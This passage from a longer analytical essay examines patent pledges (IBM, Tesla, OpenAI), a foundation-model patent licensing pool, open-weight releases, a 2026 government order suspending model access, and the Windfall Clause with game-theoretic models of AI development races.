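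Citations are still some evidence of a patent's value. In *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions*, Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999) asked about the value of 964 inventions and found that the more valuable ones had been cited more often. But citations are an imperfect measure of use, because a company can use a patented method without citing the patent, or cite a patent it doesn't use.

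This helps to reconcile the two findings about IBM. Many open source programmers oppose software patents on principle, and small firms often can't afford to file them, so a start-up that released a product because of IBM's pledge would usually not appear in the citation data. Most outsiders who do file software patents are probably companies selling ordinary commercial software, which the pledge did not protect. The citation studies therefore mostly tracked people to whom IBM had offered nothing.

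That accounts for citations staying flat, but not for a fall. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and colleagues raise the possibility that a pledge signals low value. Engineers who hear that IBM is giving something away may conclude that it isn't worth much. A pledge could also raise citations without anyone using the inventions more. An American company that knowingly infringes a patent can owe up to three times the normal damages, so some engineers avoid reading competitors' patents. A pledge makes reading them safer, which could lead engineers to cite them more.

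The choice of patents matters too. The patents in IBM's pledge and the Eco-Patent Commons had attracted less interest than similar ones, and both pledges did poorly on citations. De Rassenfosse and Palangkaraya found the largest increase in citations for better patents.

Tesla pledged nearly all its patents, including those central to its business, so weak patents cannot explain its result. Wang attributes the result to the good-faith condition, which makes it risky for other companies to enforce patents on improvements to Tesla's technology. Companies that wanted a long relationship with Tesla might accept this risk and work on closely related inventions, which would explain why similarity to Tesla's technology rose while the number of inventions did not.

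Lack of awareness probably explains the failure of the Eco-Patent Commons better than it explains the results of the other pledges. Tesla's announcement was widely reported, and IBM aimed its announcement at a community that was following its fight with SCO.

Members of a patent-sharing network do know about it, because they have joined. Kwon, Lee and colleagues studied the Open Invention Network, whose members share patents to protect Linux, and found that its leading members had more patent applications, citations and joint projects than companies outside it. The leading members may already have been strong in these respects when they joined, so this is weak evidence that sharing helped them.

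### When owners had no choice

Governments and courts have sometimes opened patents against the owner's wishes. Researchers can learn more from these cases than from voluntary pledges, because the owner neither chose which patents to give up nor attached conditions to them. Wang collects the main results.

| What opened the patents | Effect on later inventions |
|---|---|
| US courts invalidated patents | 50% more |
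| The European Patent Office invalidated patents | 16% more |
| A US law of the First World War period opened enemy-owned patents to American firms | 20% more |
| A 1956 court settlement made Bell license its patents free of charge | More, except in telecommunications |

Bell was the American telephone monopoly, and the settlement, a consent decree, ended a government antitrust case against it. The decree left the monopoly in place. Companies in other industries built on Bell's inventions, but freeing the patents did little for competitors in telecommunications, because Bell still controlled the network and bought most of its equipment from itself.

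The two figures for invalidation come from studies that accounted for the fact that courts do not strike down patents at random. A patent that someone pays lawyers to attack is likely to be in demand already. IPdigIT's *Do patent rights facilitate or impede cumulative innovation* (2014) describes how the American study, by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, allowed for this before arriving at 50%. For Europe, *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, by Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg, used staff shortages at the patent office, which affect whether a patent survives a challenge but have nothing to do with how useful the invention is. It found that the increase came from cases where removing one patent gave other companies substantial freedom to operate, meaning that no other patent stood in their way.

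Patents do not always hold others back. Wang also cites a study by Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who found that patents on human genes had no discernible effect on later research. Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, however, found that scientists cited a published discovery 9% to 17% less after its inventors received a patent on it.

The 50% figure is therefore a poor forecast of a patent pledge's effect. Someone had wanted the invalidated patents badly enough to fight over them, and afterwards anyone could use the inventions permanently and without conditions. Owners often pledge patents they can spare, and they attach terms to their use.

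The later version of the European study, *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, shows that a voluntary pledge is likely to fall short for high-value patents. Invalidation increased follow-on innovation most for patents of low or high value. Invalidating low-value patents led mostly to modest inventions in markets where the owner did not compete. Nobody had licensed these patents before, probably because negotiating a licence cost more than the invention was worth to both sides. Invalidating high-value patents led mostly to valuable inventions in the owner's own market. The owner had refused to license these patents because competition would have reduced its profits.

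A pledge can easily solve the problem with low-value patents, because it replaces hundreds of small negotiations with one public statement and costs the owner almost nothing. But owners have a strong incentive not to solve the problem with high-value patents.

### What a useful pledge needs

A rough formula shows how a pledge can fail. Let N be the number of companies that could use the technology and k the share of them that know of the pledge and trust it. Let f be the share of those for whom the pledged patents are the only thing in the way, v the value of using the technology, and c the cost of accepting the conditions. The value that reaches outsiders is then

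N · k · f · (v − c),

as long as v is larger than c. If it isn't, nobody uses the pledge.

In an invented case with 1,000 companies, k is 20%, f is 25%, v is $2 million and c is $500,000. Fifty companies use the technology and gain $1.5 million each, for a total of $75 million. If every company knew of the pledge and trusted it, the total would be $375 million. Removing the conditions instead would raise the total only to $100 million. In this example the pledging company should focus on publicity and binding wording, but with other numbers the conditions could matter most.

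The terms are multiplied, so if one is close to zero, the product is too. For the Eco-Patent Commons, k was close to zero, since hardly anyone seems to have known of it. For TurboHercules, f was close to zero, because IBM listed 106 patents and its pledge covered two of them. Under Tesla's pledge, c may well be larger than v for a young company whose main asset is a patent on electric cars.

Of these, f is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Tesla's pledge of all its patents does better on f than IBM's list of 500, but it may still not be enough, because other companies may own patents on the same technology. A competitor may also need things that patents don't contain, such as the engineers' experience or access to customers. Bell's competitors in telecommunications got its patents but still could not enter the market.

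A patent owner would help outsiders most by opening its best patents to direct competitors, but it would also be most tempted to break that pledge. The owner has much less to lose outside its own market. Bell's patents led to new inventions in industries where Bell did not operate, and IBM's promise helped open source start-ups. An owner could unconditionally pledge every patent needed in such fields and have little reason to regret it later. Competitors in the owner's market will usually have to wait for a court or regulator to give them access.

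## Promises of access to AI

An AI developer could pledge all its patents without making it any easier for outsiders to use its models. Using a model requires a copy of it or permission to use someone else's copy, and patents usually control neither.

### What controls access

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and offer hosted access, in which customers send requests to a model running on computers the developer controls. Training a comparable model requires the methods, the data and far more computing power than running one.

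| What an outsider may want | What stands in the way | What a patent pledge would change |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | The developer keeps the weights secret | Nothing |
| Use of the hosted service | Price and terms of service | Nothing |
| The training methods | Trade secrets and a few patents | Only the patented steps |
| Computing power | The cost of chips and electricity | Almost nothing |
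| Freedom to build similar product features | Patents | A good deal |

OpenAI's patents are consistent with this. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counted 69 patent families, or groups of filings on the same invention, that OpenAI owned in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them and got the other 20 by buying two companies. PatentVest found none on how OpenAI designs its models, trains them or controls their behavior. Most of the 49 cover product features, such as ways to edit text with ChatGPT. The finding is uncertain, because PatentVest's own table puts six filings under training, scaling and safety. Patent offices also publish applications only about 18 months after filing, so OpenAI's newest ones were not yet public.

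OpenAI published some of its most influential methods years ago, so nobody can patent them now, and it keeps others as trade secrets. A patent expires and its text explains the invention, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as the company can keep it. In the formula N · k · f · (v − c), f is the share of companies for whom the pledged patents are the only obstacle. Among companies that want OpenAI's strongest models, f must be close to zero, because they also lack its trade secrets. It is higher among companies that already have a good model and want to build similar products around it.

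### OpenAI's patent pledge

When OpenAI's founders introduced the organization in 2015, they wrote that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI*, 2024). The promise required nothing of OpenAI at first, since it filed no patents until 2022. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that by August 2024 OpenAI was asking patent offices for highly accelerated grants, and lists eleven OpenAI patents and applications published that year.

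OpenAI made a narrower promise, about its patents, on 11 October 2024 (date from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy*, 2024). The current four-sentence text, OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), vaguely commits the company to using its patents in a way that supports innovation and its mission. Its one specific pledge is to use them only "defensively", a word it does not define. The pledge holds as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim, start a proceeding, help someone else act against OpenAI, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

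These conditions go well beyond ordinary defensive termination. The word "claim" isn't limited to patents, so on a literal reading a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright would lose the pledge's protection. The harm clause is even broader. The law firm MBHB argued in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that it could cover competing with OpenAI, criticizing it, or selling OpenAI's users a model that makes things up. A court might well refuse to count criticism as harm, but competition is harder to exclude because a rival that takes OpenAI's customers harms OpenAI. Rivals are also the companies most likely to need its patents.

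Tesla's definition of good faith is also broad, but it lists specific acts, so a lawyer could use it to advise a start-up on whether it was safe, which nobody could do with a term as vague as "harm".

In *OpenAI's patent pledge*, Gabriela Lenarczyk and Mateo Aboy interpret the pledge in light of the Moderna ruling, in which an English judge treated a pledge as consent that its maker could revoke. They note that OpenAI's pledge, unlike traditional ones, depends on how the other party behaves, and they conclude that it will be hard for others to rely on.

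Unlike Moderna's text, OpenAI's has no notice calling its statements "neither promises nor guarantees", so a judge could more easily find that OpenAI meant to bind itself. But it sets no end date or rule for revocation, and it imposes no duty on anyone who buys the patents. If a court treated the text as simple consent, OpenAI could probably withdraw it by editing the page, and users would be exposed to patent suits from that day.

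MBHB argued that a statement on a website is only an aspiration and would give no defence against an infringement claim, but that seems too strong. Moderna's press release gave Pfizer and BioNTech a defence for 17 months, and an American start-up that had invested because of OpenAI's pledge could try promissory estoppel.

OpenAI also gave up little. In October 2024, MBHB found only 11 US patents granted to the company, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. The pledge still lets OpenAI enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and terms of service, as the law professor Shubha Ghosh explained in Syracuse University's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*. OpenAI will therefore probably keep its word for a long time without much effort, at least until a competitor copies a profitable product. The harm clause would probably let it sue then without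 breaking the pledge.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch on 8 April 2026 with Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech on its board. Its members license each other their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and members cannot transfer it or pass it on, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

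The founders call SAIL a "shared patent commons" and expect it to help spread the benefits of AI broadly. In a patent commons, though, anyone may use the patents. SAIL's licences go only to members, so it is closer to a patent pool, in which owners license one another.

The licence is also narrow. As Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported, it leaves out hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of models for particular fields. The launch announcement mentions more than 33,000 patent families that members have filed or bought since 2019, but that appears to be their total across all technologies. Scherer's article includes an estimate of how much would qualify:

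| Member | Share of its own patents that would qualify | Share of SAIL's qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

Anthropic opens the largest share of its patent portfolio, but that portfolio is tiny. PatentVest counted about 17 patent families, nearly all of them bought from others, so 41% would be perhaps seven. In return, Anthropic gets licences from IBM and Microsoft, which own more than nine-tenths of the qualifying patents, so joining looks like a good deal for Anthropic.

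Members have better reason to trust SAIL than outsiders have to trust OpenAI's pledge. They sign a contract, pay for membership and exchange licences, which meets the requirement of consideration that many pledges fail. A member sued by another over a covered patent could defend itself with a signed licence. Each member also has something to lose if the arrangement collapses, and this stake works much like the hostages in Williamson's account of trade between firms.

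The public gets no rights from any of this, though it may benefit indirectly if developers spend less on lawsuits and competition leads them to pass on the savings. A start-up can join SAIL for a fee that is small compared with the cost of a patent suit, but membership won't give it model weights, data or computing power. Some of the companies whose patents might worry it most, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Nvidia, had not joined as of April. Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members seven weeks after its launch.

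SAIL has no standards body behind it, as CMS noted, so no one is in a position to ask its members for FRAND commitments to outsiders. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk expect questions about such obligations to arise.

### Open weights

A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing its trained parameters, so that others can run it themselves. This completes the transfer for that model, so G falls to almost zero once thousands of people have copies.

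On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a large model for coding and other long tasks, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). People can download the weights from several companies' platforms, and seven other companies offered the model as a hosted service on the first day. Those copies would still work if Meta stopped supporting the model.

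The model has 816 billion parameters, so its weights take up 816 gigabytes even at one byte each. Running it at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Most people will therefore have to use a hosted version, but they can choose among hosts.

A licence still limits what people may do with published weights. Meta's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. A licence can also end for users who bring certain lawsuits, which is called defensive termination. OpenMDW-1.1, a proposed licence for AI models discussed in *For Approval* on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, has such a clause. Those users would keep their copies but lose the right to use them.

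Above all, a release promises nothing about the next model. Meta's record shows how much can change between releases.

| Date | What Meta said or did |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Began publishing weights with its Llama models |
| July 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published a long case for open source AI |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened |
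| 8 April 2026 | Released a stronger model, Muse Spark, without its weights |
| 10 August 2026 | Published small models called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 15 October 2026 | Published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open |

In the 2024 essay, which the website Intelligibberish quotes, Zuckerberg called open source AI "the world's best shot at harnessing this technology" for everyone's prosperity and security. Twenty-one months later, Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed release of Muse Spark as a shift away from that strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

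In August, Meta made a more specific promise, naming the model and saying the weights would come in the next few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Meta kept this promise, which anyone could check. It released the weights after a little over nine weeks, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they were for the model Meta had named.

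OpenAI turned away from open weights earlier. In 2015 it said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, but in its April 2018 charter it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce such publishing. In 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, then published it that November. In 2020 it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only as a hosted service. It published weights again in August 2025, but not those of its best models.

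Neither company broke a definite promise when it withheld a stronger model. Zuckerberg had argued for openness without committing Meta to publish every model, and encouraging researchers to publish does not oblige anyone to release weights. Developers who built their businesses on Llama could have complained that Meta had changed direction, but they would have had little evidence to support a legal claim.

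Meta's commercial position probably explains much of the change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that open models gave the company influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access. Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Meta shared more because it was behind. The leading companies, whose models people most want, gain least from publishing them.

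Safety also makes a binding promise harder. A developer cannot take back published weights if the model turns out to help people build weapons, so it would be reckless to promise to publish every future model. The promise would need an exception for dangerous models, but a loosely worded exception would also let the developer withhold models for commercial reasons. The developer could narrow the exception by publishing its safety thresholds in advance and letting an independent evaluator apply them. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its own safety framework, but Meta made that assessment itself.

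### Hosted access and the June 2026 order

With hosted access, the developer can change the price, the usage limits or the model itself while keeping the service's name. A paying customer has a contract, but the developer writes it and usually reserves the right to change the service. Users of a free version have even less to enforce. The developer's gain from breaking the promise, G, stays high for as long as the promise lasts, because the developer could save money at any time by offering less.

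A government can also stop a developer from providing the access it promised. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all customers the same day, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. American export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic probably had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, and the law firm advised other developers to consider whether they would need one.

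The department withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, in a letter of 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Bove (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted, however, that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

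RANE (2026) reported that, once the service came back, Fable 5 would start handing some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Even a perfectly credible promise from Anthropic would not have helped its customers in June, since a company cannot keep a promise if the law forbids it. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would at least let users know in advance what might interrupt a service.

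Governments have less power over model weights that are already public. They can forbid companies to host a model or publish the next one, but they cannot find and delete every copy. If a similar order had come after Muse Spark Open's release, its users would have found it much easier than Anthropic's customers to keep access.

### Whether competition makes promises unnecessary

Promises of access would matter less if competition spread the benefits anyway. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business had kept only about 2.2% of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products, without being promised a share.

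A short calculation shows where such a small number comes from. Suppose an invention is worth 1 a year to society forever. The innovator keeps a share a in the first year, and that share shrinks at a rate λ as competitors catch up. If people discount future gains at a rate ρ, the whole benefit is worth 1/ρ today and the innovator's part is worth a/(ρ + λ). The innovator's share of the total is then

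aρ / (ρ + λ).

Nordhaus put a at about 7% and λ at about 20% a year. With ρ at 9%, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2%.

AI developers would keep a larger share of the gains than Nordhaus estimated if they could charge more at the start or hold their lead for longer. With hypothetical values of 30% for a and 5% for λ, the innovator's share would be about 19%, nearly nine times his estimate, though most of the gains would still go to others.

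Some recent evidence suggests that competitors still catch up quickly. Nolan reports that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have come close to the best American ones. Competitors can also copy a leader's abilities through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Ars Technica reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, which suggests that it threatens their lead. If the government gives them that help, λ will fall, so the speed of catching up depends partly on policy.

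Other evidence suggests that developers may keep a larger share. They offer their best models only as hosted services, so competitors cannot study the weights, and few companies can pay for the computing power to train a rival. Investors also seem to expect large profits. PatentVest gives OpenAI's reported valuation as about $852 billion in March 2026. If that were 2.2% of the gains from OpenAI's work, the total would be about $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Investors may believe that, or they may expect OpenAI to keep far more than 2.2%. The comparison is rough because a valuation also includes ordinary returns on invested money, which Nordhaus left out of his estimate.

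His estimate also averages over half a century in which no company came close to owning a general substitute for human work. It measures how gains are split between innovators and everyone else, but not how they are distributed within the second group. Someone who loses a job to AI and cannot afford the best models may gain little from lower prices.

Competition gives a developer a reason to offer good access, because its customers can switch to a rival. That reason would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead. Model weights that rivals had already published would still be available, but those models might be much less capable than the leader's.

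## Contracts to give away extreme profits

A developer that pulled far ahead of its rivals could earn more than any company in history, and its shareholders could keep most of it. The Windfall Clause is a contract in which a company agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) worked out how it might operate.

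### The terms

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as yearly profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Any organization that might earn this much from AI could sign a contract to share its windfall, but the paper is mainly about private companies, which lead the field.

The company signs a contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The distributor can sue to enforce the contract, whereas nobody holds a contract under a patent pledge.

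O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. One is a fund whose expert managers would look for the projects that do most for human welfare. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

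### What a company would owe

The amount a company gives away depends on its profits as a share of world output. Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, as with income tax. O’Keefe and colleagues offered the schedule in the first two columns as an illustration. The other columns apply it to a company whose profits equal 2% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
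|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A company whose profits equal 2% of world output owes 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of its profits. If world output is $120 trillion, a round figure for illustration, the company earns $2.4 trillion and donates about $251 billion. If its profits were 10% of world output, it would donate about 18% of them. A company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns, so it has no reason to hold its profits just below a threshold.

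In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%. AI developers are much further from that level. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. With world output at $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits reached $120 billion, and would reach the 20% rate only at $1.2 trillion.

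The small payments between 0.1% and 1% are meant to let the company and the distributor practise while little is at stake. They are also meant to be evidence that the company intended to be bound, which makes it harder for the company to deny this later.

Anthropic's figures also show a drawback of using profits as the trigger. A company can become very large and influential while spending everything it earns on growth. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using the company's stock-market value instead, since managers can't easily push it down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

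### Signing before anyone expects the money

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies should sign early because the promise costs them little when a windfall is still unlikely and far off. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. With world output forecast at $268 trillion, the company would then owe about $488 billion a year. They take 10% off the value of a payment for each year of delay, which makes all the payments together worth $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

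Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars. Discounting the more usual way, by dividing by 1.1 for each year, raises the expected cost to about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

The low expected cost also supports the legal argument for such a promise. Directors have a duty to shareholders to act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might object to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues looked mainly at the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Judges there largely defer to directors' business decisions and accept that a gift can benefit a company by earning it goodwill.

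A gift must also be reasonable in size. As a guide, Delaware judges have used the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum that the parties valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income. A payment under the clause could exceed that range.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a judge should assess the promise as it stood on the day the company made it. They compare the promise to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005. Later that year, it granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd for a company of Facebook's size, but the options were worth far less when it granted them.

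Shareholders who waited for the windfall before suing over a Windfall Clause would probably be too late. Delaware normally gives them three years to challenge directors for breaching their duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year contract for ships that the company had signed in 1986, arguing that each year's performance was a fresh wrong. The judge held that any wrong lay in signing the contract and that the later payments were simply debts.

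The argument weakens as the chance of a windfall grows. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years. By O'Keefe and colleagues' method, the expected cost of signing would be $170 billion, about 260 times that in their example. Its directors would find that much harder to defend as a gift. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would have more freedom to sign because they must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

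The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the most reason to refuse to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and say that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. In 2020 they worried that time to get companies to sign was running out.

Critics might also doubt that a promise can be both cheap for companies and valuable to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the promise could calm fears about AI even if the company never had to pay, and that the public should discount distant benefits less steeply than shareholders do. But the promise can calm fears only if people believe the company would pay.

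### Making it binding

The distributor can supply the consideration that American contract law requires, for example by agreeing to set up programmes and publicize the donor. Even without consideration, the clause may bind the company through promissory estoppel. Under the standard summary of American contract law, promises to charities are binding without proof that anyone relied on them. A charity would therefore not be hurt in the same way if it admitted that it had not relied on a pledge, as Pfizer and BioNTech did with Moderna's. California and New York still require some action in response to the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would be enough.

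Even if a contract is binding, the remedy for breaking it can be weak. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, is about what an English court would order if a company broke the contract. Courts there normally award damages for losses that both sides could have foreseen. If the company broke the contract before the windfall arrived, a judge who doubted it would ever arrive might dismiss the loss as speculation and award almost nothing.

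A judge could order the company to carry out the contract instead, but courts rarely do so when money would be an adequate remedy. They also refuse when the other side gave nothing in return, or when the order would force the company to break a deal with an innocent third party. So a company close to a breakthrough could sell its technology to an outsider and pay modest damages.

The law student suggests having an agreed panel of experts set the damages. The student also suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique. Neither is certain to work. For example, the company would want sceptics on the panel.

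This problem should be smaller once the profits have arrived, because the distributor can then sue for a definite sum. But the company may still gain by refusing to pay. If it owes $251 billion and the distributor has a 90% chance of winning that amount in court, refusing saves the company about $25 billion on average, minus legal fees. By the condition G ≤ pL + R, it will pay voluntarily only if the damage to its reputation would cost it at least that much.

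### A model of the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether competing developers would want to sign a windfall clause. They started from an earlier model of a race to build transformative AI. Each company has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins.

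The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that destroys everyone's gains. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a losing company gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's victory. At e = 0, a company is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at e = 1, it minds a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the company in second place can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the companies. It therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is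 at least e, so the race is dangerous when the lead is narrow or enmity is strong.

Under a Windfall Clause the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies don't value the donated money as highly as their own. Bova and colleagues call this donation enmity, written here as d, and a donated dollar is worth 1 − d to winner and loser alike. The same reasoning gives the leader's new safety level:

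s = Δ(1 − τd) / (e(1 − τ)), up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety without a clause is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the companies agree to donate half the prize and d is 0.2, safety rises to 0.72 and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the follower's from 0.2 to about 0.47. Both do better because the donation shrinks the gap between winning and losing, so the follower has less reason to cut corners.

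Whether companies sign depends on how much they dislike the donation and how dangerous the race is. Suppose two companies decide before either knows its capability, with μ at 2 and e at 0.5. Without a clause, each expects a payoff of about 0.58. If a clause gives away the whole prize, they have no reason to race, so they choose full safety and each gets 1 − d, where d is how much it dislikes the donation. They are better off signing if d is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race is more dangerous and each company is less likely to win, so companies would sign even if they disliked the donation somewhat more than a rival's victory.

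Every company benefits from a safer race, so each would like the others to sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues solve this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A company then compares everyone signing with nobody signing. But a single refusal would stop the scheme.

They also conclude that companies would rarely want to leave once they learned their positions, which would make an early clause credible. But their formulas suggest a large exception. A leader whose advantage is at least e would be completely safe even without the clause, so the clause costs it τd and brings it no benefit. With μ at 2 and e at 0.5, this happens in 56% of races between two companies and 24% of races between five.

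Even a leader with a small advantage would want to renegotiate. In the example with a lead of 0.2, giving away about 65% of the prize is enough for complete safety. A company that had signed for 100% would ask for a reduction, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, though it would still prefer the full donation to having no clause. The distributor could refuse. But if it feared losing in court, it might accept less, and the contract would need to say who could approve such a deal.

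The clause's effect on safety depends on who chooses where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on an online forum, objects to letting the chief executive direct the donations. In the model, if the winner values money it directs as much as money it keeps, and the loser dislikes those donations as much as it dislikes the winner's profits, the formula goes back to Δ/e and the clause does not improve safety. To improve safety, the money has to go to a recipient that the losing companies also like.

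Another model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), covers when companies deploy an advanced system. In the model, the pressure to deploy first disappears if rivals share the prize equally. The paper presents a Windfall Clause as a way to achieve this. But a clause that pays charities gives a losing company nothing directly, so the result applies only to the extent that the loser cares about the charities.

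Both models are about behaviour before the race ends, and Bova and colleagues assume that the winner then pays. By then, the winner has already benefited from a safer race. The models give companies a reason to sign, but the winner's reason to pay still has to come from the courts and its reputation.

### Ways to avoid paying

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike thought it would be extremely hard to draft a clause that could withstand a rich company's search for loopholes. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company that makes $11 trillion in a year and would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause. If its opponents had spent $10 million on drafting, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubted that courts had ever seen a spending ratio much above a thousand to one. In the most lopsided case he found, two activists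 spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars.

His figures fit a clause that gives away everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative schedule, with world output at $120 trillion, the company would owe about $2 trillion, still far more than anyone has ever spent on a lawsuit. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, the outcome depends on the facts and the judge. That seems right for a dispute over clear wording, but a vague clause would give the lawyers much more to argue over.

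O'Keefe and colleagues address several ways a company might avoid sharing its profits. It might assign them to a subsidiary or parent that had not signed, so the contract they propose would bind the parent and count the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. A company might also pay out the money as dividends before the distributor could claim it, but it can legally pay dividends only from what is left after its debts.

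They argue that selling the technology to a company outside the clause would not benefit shareholders either. In their example, the technology is worth X trillion dollars, of which shareholders would get a third and the distributor the rest. The sale price also counts as profit, so shareholders would get only a third of it, and they would lose money if the technology sold for less than X trillion dollars.

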